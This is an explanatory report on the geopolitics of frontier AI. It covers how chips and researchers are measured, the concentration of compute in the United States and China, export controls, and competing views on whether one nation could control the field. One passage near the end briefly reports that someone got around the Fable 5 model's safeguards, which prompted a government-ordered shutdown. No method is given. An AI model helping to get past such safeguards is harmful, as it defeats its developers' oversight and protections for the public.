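# How concentrated are the compute and talent behind frontier AI, and could one nation control them?

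## What frontier AI needs, and how to measure whether it is concentrated

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the work of building them. Companies do nearly all of this work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which 87 came from industry. The companies need money, data and electricity, but arguments about national control mostly concern specialised chips and skilled researchers. The United States has a large share of both. People disagree about whether its government could therefore decide who builds and uses frontier AI, partly because they use the same words for different measurements.

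### What the chips do

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters, adds up the products and repeats this through many layers to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training runs the same arithmetic over a vast body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so AI chips are designed to do many thousands of them at once, far more than an ordinary processor can. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known AI chips, and Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) design their own. Compute is the capacity these chips provide for training and running models.

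Some arithmetic shows why developers need so many. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Stanford HAI puts reported parameter counts near one trillion and the training sets of leading models in the tens of trillions of tokens. With one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,900 years to complete a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 would need a week at peak speed, or three weeks at a more realistic third of peak. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which can cut the total computation by a factor of ten or more, though experiments and failed runs add to it.

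Serving a finished model takes many chips for a different reason. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least thirteen chips just to hold its parameters, and a popular service runs many copies. The research group Epoch AI found that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

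### What the researchers do

Researchers specify what the chips compute. They choose and clean the data, design the layers, decide which behaviour to reward and work out why a run has gone wrong. Some of their ideas have the same effect as buying more hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the example of less precise numbers, which developers learned to use in their models and chip designers built hardware to support. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so moving from 32 bits to 8 raised it about fourfold, though little more can be gained this way.

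More recently, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several benchmarks and credits the pruning, deduplication and curation of the training data. Those results don't show that the models are equal overall, and the institute still needed a cluster to train its model. But the case suggests that skill can replace some compute. Chips have to be physically shipped across borders, whereas skill can spread when researchers emigrate or publish methods that anyone with the hardware can use.

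### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much in computing power for a plain count to be useful. The usual measure is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates the total by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. ("Dense" means the chip doesn't skip zeros.) Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

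Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good worked example because none of its chips are Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), it holds about 104,700 Ascend 910C chips and 7,700 of the older 910B, or 112,400 in all. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts their combined peak at 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Dividing by the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ gives about 81,000 H100-equivalents, so the average chip there equals 0.72 of an H100. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has roughly 7% of its computing capacity. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements, and revises them. On 6 November 2026 it cut its figure for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

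The unit also omits memory and network speed. It measures peak arithmetic, which a chip reaches only if data arrives fast enough. The data comes from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes. If those 80 gigabytes are 8-bit parameters and the chip is producing one token for one user, the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the processor is idle the rest of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users in one pass, but memory still often limits speed. The network often does too, because the thirteen or more chips that share a model have to keep exchanging intermediate results.

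A newer measure that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication shows how much this matters. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to research collected under Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Counting H100-equivalents also leaves out software, so it probably overstates China's capacity. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. An H100-equivalent at Horinger is therefore likely to yield less useful work than one in Memphis.

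### Location, ownership and use

National totals also depend on whether each chip is counted by where it stands, who owns it, or who runs models on it. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, these three methods can assign the same chip to Malaysia, the United States or China. Oracle, an American company, has GPUs there in leased buildings. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) identified ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, as Oracle's largest GPU customer, and reported that most of Oracle's GPU capacity in South-East Asia was "widely believed" to go to ByteDance.

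"Widely believed" is weak evidence for the size of the arrangement, but a similar later deal has reported figures. Tencent, another Chinese company, leased about 100,000 advanced Oracle chips in South-East Asian data centres for five years for about $7 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Dina (2026) in *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*. Tencent cannot get chips of this kind in China.

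Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a planned cluster in Malaysia that a Malaysian firm, Aolani Cloud, would own and ByteDance would use. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI is the owner and Anthropic is a user. Both are American, so counting the chips by owner or by user gives the same national totals, but the choice makes a large difference to any ranking of companies. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

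Sometimes the owner of the chips is not publicly known. The DayOne campus at Nusajaya, also in Johor, holds an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, seven times as many as Horinger, and Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) lists their owner as unknown. A table of compute by location can include that site, but a table by ownership or use would be incomplete.

The right measure depends on the question. The location of compute determines whose police and courts can reach the machines, its ownership determines which company a government can order to end a contract, and its use is the best guide to whose models get built. Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States measures location, not use. American rules have begun to shift from location towards use. Chinese firms could not import the best chips directly after 2022, so they turned to renting them in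 South-East Asia. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that new curbs in November 2026 aim to close that route.

### The concentration index

Once every chip or researcher has a country, one number can summarise how uneven the shares are. The concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 if one country has everything and 1/*n* if *n* countries have equal shares. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight, so many small holders hardly affect H. The inverse, 1/H, is easier to picture because it is the "effective number of countries", the number of countries with equal shares that would produce the same H.

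In a hypothetical world where country A has 60% of the compute, B has 30% and C has 10%, H = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and 1/H is about 2.2. This means the compute is about as concentrated as if slightly more than two countries shared it equally.

Now suppose those are shares by location, and companies from B rent half of the compute in A. By use, A has 30%, B has 60% and C still has 10%. The index is 0.46 by either measure, although A leads by location and B leads by use. The index also doesn't measure dependence. If A, B and C all buy their chips from one factory in a fourth country, the index stays at 0.46, even though that fourth country may have more power over the other three than any of them has over the rest.

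### Concentration, monopoly and denial

People often confuse three claims about an input to frontier AI. The first is that the input is concentrated, meaning that a few countries hold most of it. The second is that one country has a monopoly, with no significant supply elsewhere. The third is that a country can deny the input to a particular rival.

The chip supply chain has examples of concentration, monopoly and denial. High-bandwidth memory is concentrated but not a national monopoly, since most of it is made by two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. The United States used denial when it restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It did so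 through export controls, which require a government licence to send chips, tools or technology abroad and in this case bound a foreign supplier.

A country can deny others a product it does not make if it controls a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. Even with a monopoly, denial works only if the rule binds every supplier that matters, the goods do not leak, and the target has no adequate substitute. China has had both leaks and a substitute. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled there by the end of 2025, and its middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

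Epoch AI found that the median leading chip was last used to train a frontier model 3.9 years after its release. A country cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has, but they gradually drop out of use in frontier training, so the cutoff may have a larger effect in its fourth year than in its first.

### Who counts as foreign

Claims about researchers are similarly loose. A researcher may be foreign-born, foreign-educated (which usually means having a first degree from abroad) or a foreign national, meaning someone without the host country's citizenship. Someone who moved from Shanghai to California at the age of four, studied at Berkeley and became an American citizen is only foreign-born. Someone from Ohio with a first degree from Toronto is only foreign-educated. An engineer who grew up and studied in Bangalore and works in San Francisco on a visa is all three, but would stop being a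 foreign national on becoming an American citizen.

Published counts often assign researchers to the country of their first degree, because a CV nearly always lists the degree and seldom gives a birthplace or citizenship. This method counts a Chinese citizen who came to America for university at eighteen as American. Citizenship usually matters most for questions of state power, because visas and deemed-export rules depend on it. Under those rules, the US treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's own country, with an exception for permanent residents. A high foreign-born share is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of how many of a laboratory's staff a government could bar from the work or send home.

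### Forms of national control

National control is a state's power to decide who can build or use frontier AI. It can take several forms, which a state can combine.

- Under reporting and testing rules, developers must tell the state about large training runs or let its examiners try a model before release.
- Under licensing, a developer needs the state's permission to train or release a model above some threshold.
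- Export controls require a government licence before chips, tools or technology go abroad.
- Rules on remote access oblige companies that rent out compute to turn away certain customers or obtain a licence to serve them.
- Through visas, deemed-export rules and security clearances, the state decides which people may work on frontier models.
- As a large customer or part-owner, the state gets a say in what a company builds and for whom.
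- Emergency powers let the government order private companies to put its work ahead of other customers' work.
- Under nationalisation, the state takes over the companies or their data centres.
- In a state-run project, the government brings chips and researchers into a single programme of its own, with or without a ban on private rivals.

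## Three views of whether one nation can hold frontier AI

People who ask whether one nation can hold frontier AI nearly always mean the United States, but by "hold" they may mean staying ahead of China, commanding the companies that build the models, or keeping the technology from everyone else. A country could manage one of these and fail at the others. Some writers think the United States has enough compute to lead in frontier AI and control it. Others say that no nation has a monopoly on chips or talent. A third group accepts that chips and talent are concentrated, but in an alliance whose members depend on one another.

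### The United States has enough compute to lead and to control

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, that the US government will have some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) project under way by 2027 or 2028. AGI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Aschenbrenner had worked on safety at OpenAI and by 2024 had founded an AGI-focused investment firm, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

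Aschenbrenner's reasons mostly concern motive. He argues that superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, would be a military technology so powerful that a lead of months could decide a war. He thinks a private company could not protect it from Chinese spies, and that officials would not leave such a weapon to a chief executive. His precedents are the pandemic, when Congress went from inattention to spending trillions within weeks, and the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full effort began only in December 1941. These cases are fair evidence that Washington can start late and then move very fast, but they don't show that it could get the chips and people it needed, which he largely assumes.

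Two other sources argue for that missing part: the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their shared argument has four premises:

1. Compute decides who builds the best models. Talent, data and energy count for little without enough chips.
2. The United States has several times as much compute as China, and the companies that make the most advanced chips are American or allied.
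3. Chinese developers keep up largely by getting at American technology, through smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models.
4. The US government can close off most of that access if it chooses to.

The United States can therefore secure a substantial lead. Aschenbrenner expects officials to turn that lead into control by taking charge of the leading companies once they see what is at stake.

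In "Why America wins", the AI Futures Project estimates that America had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, and expects little change through 2027. Yet in the group's scenario China trails by only three to six months, because a single project trains each model and a country's chips are spread over many projects. China pools two-thirds of its chips in one national effort, which then has 10% of the world's compute. American chips stay scattered, and the largest American project has 15–20%. That project therefore has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's, although America has five times as many chips.

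The group also expects the lead to depend on enforcement. With lax export controls, it foresees a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. With strict ones, which it thinks would cost a few hundred million dollars, it foresees a strong lead lasting beyond 2035. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if the period of very rapid AI progress comes only in the 2030s. Its claim therefore covers a window of several years, and anyone who expects slower progress has less reason to accept it.

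On talent, the AI Futures Project argues that new methods leak between companies too quickly for either country to keep much of an edge, and that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, a research workforce a thousand times larger speeds up progress only 25-fold, so it says that a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". But if the relationship is a power law, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.47, and four times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 1.9. That is not negligible when the leading American project has at most twice the compute of its Chinese rival.

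Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is more confident. Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class researchers but says they lack the chips to compete. It thinks they have stayed close through evasion of export controls and through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the United States and its allies stop both, Anthropic thinks they could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that the lead could then grow, because a laboratory with more chips runs more experiments and so finds more algorithmic improvements, and its better models help to build their successors.

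The newsletter ChinAI's reply to Anthropic, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accuses the company of unfounded confidence and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. The US government has since acted on one of Anthropic's requests, so there is now some evidence. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to supply Chinese clients with significant computing power. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that overseas centres provide roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the loss "sets everyone back in China". Companies seldom exaggerate bad news on earnings calls, so the rule is probably hurting Chinese firms. It is too early to tell whether it will widen the gap between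 Chinese and American models.

### No nation has a monopoly

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, called this a strategic mistake. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.

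They argue that AI has spread irreversibly since 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced. They add that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of the older ones, using each GPU more efficiently and drawing on abundant data. China is also very good at building power stations and data centres, and it planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. They conclude that an attempt to restrict access to AGI knowledge would probably fail, and would also slow the United States down. However, they accept that export controls give the United States a clear advantage in compute.

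The argument from researchers comes mainly from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his fullest public case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. He said that China makes its own AI chips, which are worse than Nvidia's, but has enough electricity to make up for this by running more of them. He also said that China has half of the world's AI researchers, and that better algorithms have done more for AI than better hardware. He concluded that China already has what it needs to build a dangerous model, and that refusing to sell it Nvidia chips cannot change that.

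Huang thinks the refusal would also do harm by giving Huawei a market to itself. Chinese developers would then tune their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to Huawei's chips, and other countries would adopt the models and chips together. In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, he cited mobile networks as a precedent. Huawei grew large by serving about a billion phone users at home without competition, then exported its 5G equipment.

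Patel objected that Huang was treating compute as a threshold when every additional chip helps. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Patel argued that with more compute, American companies reach such abilities first and have time to repair their software. He added that whoever has more chips can run a million copies of an AI hacker instead of a thousand. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of capacity, which China has in abundance. He later granted that Nvidia's sales would give China more compute, but said the benefits to American technology made up for it. Both therefore accept that withholding chips can have some effect, and they disagree about whether it is worth giving up those benefits.

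Huang's figure for researchers also changes meaning. In October 2025 he said that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, according to Fortune (2025). Later that month he said that half of them come from China, as Chon (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference*. In December he told the CSIS audience that half of them are Chinese. The wording matters because researchers who work in Beijing are evidence of China's own talent, while those who grew up in Beijing and work in California add nothing to the workforce inside China and show that American laboratories depend on people from abroad. The AI Futures Project counts foreign-born staff as an American strength, because the United States can recruit from the whole world. Its example is Ilya Sutskever, a leading American AI researcher who was born in Russia, grew up in Israel and studied in Canada.

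Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in the debate over export controls. In May 2025 Huang said the Chinese AI market would be worth about $50 billion within two or three years (Fortune, 2025). The same month, he called export control "a failure", soon after a new licence requirement had led Nvidia to write down $5.5 billion, according to Dyos (2025) in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips to China*. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter before it stopped shipping them. Huang told Patel that the controls benefit "one company", apparently meaning Anthropic. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in them, since it sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones. Neither company's estimate of what Chinese chips can do should be treated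 as conclusive.

This second position is a sound argument against monopoly. China has its own chips and researchers, and its models are not far behind the best. But those who hold this position don't deny that the United States leads. Huang told the CSIS audience that his country was "generations ahead" on chips and about six months ahead on frontier models. Even without a monopoly, a leading country can make a rival's progress slower and more expensive.

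### Only a coalition can control the inputs

Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the Rhodium Group, a firm that studies China's economy, accept that the supply of advanced chips is concentrated but deny that the United States alone controls it. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, they point out that American companies design the leading AI chips but rely on foreign manufacturers to make them. Those manufacturers in turn rely on equipment and materials from suppliers in Asia and Europe, some of which have no competitor. If several countries each supply something the others cannot replace, none of them controls the product alone, and they can withhold it from an outsider only by acting together.

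The report uses market shares to calculate scores from 0 to 4. In semiconductors, the United States scores 0.7, its partners 2.5 and China 0.6. The partners are the other G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. In cloud infrastructure, the data centres that train and run models, the United States scores 3.1 and its partners 0. Market shares are a poor guide to chokepoints, and the semiconductor score probably also understates the American position, since it averages equipment, materials and fabrication and so seems to leave out chip design, where American companies are strongest.

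China also controls some chokepoints. It scores 3.0 in critical raw materials, against 0.1 for the United States and 0.2 for the partners. It produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the fibre-optic cable that data centres need in large quantities. In October 2025 it announced that it would require licences for goods made abroad if they contained as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths, then postponed the rule for a year under a trade truce. An American attempt to cut China off could therefore lead China to restrict its own exports in response.

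Goujon and colleagues think China is the only nation with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency in everything from minerals to applications. This finding is in tension with the idea that only a coalition can succeed, and it means that China, rather than the United States, is the country most likely to do without partners one day. That is a long-term prospect, and China is still far behind in advanced chips.

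The philosopher Nick Bostrom also favours shared control, for different reasons. His 2025 paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that investors and governments around the world should own shares in the companies that build AGI. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and 26% of its economic output, so a nationalised American project would exclude most of the world's population and economy. Rivals who could buy a stake would have less reason to resent the project or race against it.

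Bostrom lists ways that other governments could influence an American AI company. They could keep it out of their markets unless it followed their laws, put diplomatic and economic pressure on Washington and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own soil. These powers don't show that American control is impossible, because Bostrom also assumes that the United States, as host, could block a product, insist on vetting a company's technical staff or even halt the development of more advanced models. He wants it to promise not to nationalise the companies, a promise that would be pointless if it lacked the power to do so. Bostrom therefore argues that one nation should not hold frontier AI alone, and the evidence that it could not has to come from the supply chain.

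The writers who expect American control want allies as well. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries to "control the whole supply chain", and Anthropic writes throughout of a lead for democracies. They differ from Goujon and colleagues over how far Washington can count on those allies. The AI Futures Project places Taiwan's TSMC "within the US sphere of influence", as though its cooperation were assured. A bill before Congress in August 2026 would test that assumption by forcing the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing certain chipmaking machines in China. If allies obey such laws, the coalition in practice carries out American policy, but if they resist or agree only in return for something, the United States must keep winning their consent.

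In 2026, soon after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, someone found a way around the model's safeguards, and an export-control order led the company to shut it off for all users. The shutdown showed that the US government can control a frontier model. Goujon and colleagues report that it also provoked a backlash from industry and middle powers, and made open-weight models more attractive because nobody can revoke access to them. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

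### Five points in dispute

Nearly everyone quoted above agrees that the United States is ahead in compute and that China has excellent researchers. They disagree about five other questions.

1. How unequal is compute? The AI Futures Project puts the ratio between the United States and China at five to one, and Anthropic cites an estimate of 11 to one if Washington tightens its controls. Goujon and colleagues calculate that American companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025. Huang told Patel that the United States has a hundred times more compute than anywhere else, which is best taken as a flourish. The other figures measure different things: chips in place, a forecast and money spent. None of them gives the size of the largest single project in each country.

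2. Do rival chips change the balance? Google's and Amazon's chips weaken Nvidia's position but not America's, so the argument depends on China's. Huang says that Huawei ships millions. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 4% of Nvidia's in total processing power. Goujon and colleagues think that China could make enough processors in 2027 for anywhere from 1.2 million to more than 6 million Huawei chips, but that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would hold back the finished product. They agree with Huang that China has enough electricity to run inefficient chips on a large scale. It still has to make the chips.

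3. Can the United States withhold chips? The AI Futures Project thinks that a modest enforcement budget would go a long way. Huang replies that withholding them has already sped up China's own chip industry, whereas Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its major chip programmes years before the controls. For Goujon and colleagues the answer also depends on allied governments and on how much retaliation everyone is willing to bear.

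4. Are researchers tied to a country? Aschenbrenner expects the state to vet and monitor a core team of a few hundred people and to limit their freedom to leave. The AI Futures Project warns that many researchers would quit if the government isolated them on a military base. Compute may attract people more reliably than rules can hold them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap in talent stems from its gap in compute, and Goujon and colleagues add that researchers move to the laboratories where they can run the most experiments.

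5. Do more chips and more people give a lasting lead? Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound. The AI Futures Project, though it too expects the United States to stay ahead, thinks that leaks keep all the big companies within about a year of one another. Goujon and colleagues find that Chinese models have trailed American ones by between three and fourteen months since 2023, while the American advantage in data-centre spending doubled from five to one to ten to one. It is also unclear how much a lead of that size is worth. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could decide a war, whereas Chessen and Martell expect AGI to resemble a general-purpose technology such as electricity, from which the country that applies it most widely gains most.

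## How much of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, estimated that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The United States therefore has about seven times as much as China, and all other countries together have about 18%. This estimate is more direct than other estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese compute because it used trade records to follow AI chips to the countries where they ended up.

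### Tracing chips from Taiwan

The method relies on packaging, a late step in chipmaking in which a plant mounts a processor on a shared base with its high-bandwidth memory. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, whichever company designed them, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report from Taipei. To reach a data centre in the United States or China, the chips then have to cross a border, where customs offices record them. Adding up those records gives a nearly complete count without anyone having to find the data centres or ask companies what they bought. Chips that China makes for itself may never cross a border, so Epoch AI adds figures for domestic production.

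Trade records also have weaknesses. They give only a shipment's value and broad product category, so an analyst has to work out which chips it contained and how much computing capacity each dollar bought. A chip may also go from Taiwan to a factory in Mexico, which builds it into a server, and then to Texas. Counting both shipments would count the chip twice, and counting only the first would attribute it to Mexico rather than the United States.

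Exporting and importing countries' customs records can also disagree. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based only on the Malaysian figures would count $3.2 billion of servers as being in Malaysia when they had gone on to China. Smuggling therefore tends to make China's share of compute look smaller than it is.

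The starting date of 2022 matters very little, because the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since then, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, everything installed by the end of 2022 would be less than 2% of capacity by the middle of 2026. Any estimate of national shares also goes out of date quickly, because a year-old figure covers less than a third of today's capacity.

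何 also reports that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. These figures are less certain than the 72% and 10%, because Epoch AI's summary doesn't include them and the news report wrongly describes Epoch AI, an independent organisation, as part of the University of Washington.

If 78% of recently added compute did go to the United States, the American lead has widened considerably. Capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so about 45% of all the compute in place by mid-2026 was added in the preceding six months. For the overall American share to have reached 72% by then, it must have been about 67% at the end of 2025. Yet 何 also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States held about 75% of frontier AI capacity at that time. Both figures could be right if the earlier estimate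 counted chips by owner, since American companies own many chips abroad.

The 18% figure is easier to reconcile with the other figures. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute, the average chip in China has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this gap to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips. A gap that large is plausible, since the average chip at Horinger has less than a third of the capacity of Google's TPUv7.

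### The concentration index for compute

The American and Chinese shares are enough to set a lower limit on the concentration index:

H ≥ 0.72² + 0.10² = 0.518 + 0.010 = 0.528

The index's exact value depends on how the remaining 18% is split among other countries. If each has a tiny share, together they add almost nothing. If one country had all of it, that would add 0.032 and bring the index to 0.56. The index is therefore between 0.53 and 0.56, and the effective number of countries is between 1.8 and 1.9.

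Nearly all of the index comes from the American share, and China contributes only 0.01, so an effective number close to two does not mean that the two countries are evenly matched. The index can also rise as China catches up. If China doubled its share to 20% entirely at the expense of smaller countries, H would rise from 0.53 to about 0.56, although the ratio of the American share to China's would halve. The index is a fair summary of how few countries have most of the compute, but the ratio between the two largest shares is a better measure of their rivalry.

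### Why other estimates differ

The best-known earlier figures come from a dataset of AI clusters, large groups of chips that work together as one machine. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%. The dataset draws on public sources and covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so these shares depend partly on which clusters it happens to include. If it included 14% of American capacity and 20% of Chinese capacity, for example, a true ratio of seven to one would appear as five to one, the ratio in the dataset.

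Chinese secrecy could cause the opposite error. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the cluster data up to July 2025, treat the Chinese figures as a lower limit because they include only verified systems. But companies elsewhere also keep clusters secret, and if both countries' totals are too low, China's share could be too high or too low. The cluster shares are also from May 2025. If growth has continued at 3.3-fold a year, about five-sixths of the compute in place by November 2026 was added after that.

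In an Epoch AI dataset from April 2026, which assigns chips to the companies that own them, Chinese companies have just over 5% of the total, half of China's share in the customs estimate. Epoch AI counts chips it infers were sold to companies based in China, including Huawei's Ascend chips and weaker models, such as the H20, that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export rules. The count excludes smuggled chips and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

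Smuggling accounts for much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips, about a third of China's compute, would raise the ownership figure to about 8%. The rest of the difference could come from the different dates of the two figures, the uncertainty in the smuggling estimate, or errors in either count.

A count by use includes rented compute. An analyst cited by Kok and colleagues estimated that overseas data centres supplied 30% of the compute available to Chinese firms before the November 2026 restrictions. If that is right, and the 10% of the world's compute inside China supplied the rest, those firms were using about 14% of the world's compute. China's share would then be 5% by ownership, 10% by location and about 14% by use.

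ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates China's total in two other ways. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, it tries to count every chip that China has obtained by any route. A companion article works backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models. The second approach doesn't depend on sales or customs records, so it could account for hidden chips. But it depends on guesses about how efficiently Chinese companies run their models, and it would also count compute rented abroad.

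Other comparisons measure the electrical power that data centres can draw, in gigawatts. Power is easier to observe than chips because a large site needs a grid connection and visible cooling equipment. But the amount of computing per watt varies between chips. In a hypothetical case where Chinese chips need twice as much power as others for the same work, a 10% Chinese share of compute would be an 18% share of power. A 72% American share of compute would be a 65% share of power, so the ratio of the American share to the Chinese share would fall from about seven to one to less than four to one.

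The conversion from power to computing also changes from year to year. In March 2025 xAI's Colossus, then the leading AI supercomputer, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of 2030 would perform 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations a second on 9 gigawatts. That would be roughly three times as much computing per watt as Colossus, so a gigawatt announced for 2030 should not be counted as equal to one built in 2024.

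The broadest electricity figures cover data centres of every kind, including those that handle email, banking and video. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States accounted for about 45% of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2024, China for 25% and Europe for 15%. China's share is much larger by this measure than by AI chips. The figures help show who has experience building and powering data centres, but they are poor evidence about frontier AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which argues that compute should be the main unit for comparing the United States and China, warns against "legibility theater", in which analysts measure whatever is easy to count.

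| Estimate | Basis | United States | China | Concentration index, at least | Effective countries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records, since 2022 | Location | 72% | about 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Known clusters, May 2025 | Location | about 75% | 15% | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Chip owners, end of 2025 | Ownership | at least 71% | just over 5% | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| All data centres, 2024 | Electricity | about 45% | about 25% | 0.26 | 3.8 |

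The American ownership share in the table is a minimum, because it covers only the five largest owners.

### How the United Arab Emirates came second

Some rankings of countries by AI compute put the United Arab Emirates second, ahead of China, because they count planned clusters as well as working ones. Epoch AI's cluster dataset has columns for each cluster's status, how certain the entry is, whether it may duplicate another, and whether a later cluster supersedes it. Anyone who adds up the H100-equivalents without filtering on those columns combines working clusters with ones that are still under construction or have only been announced.

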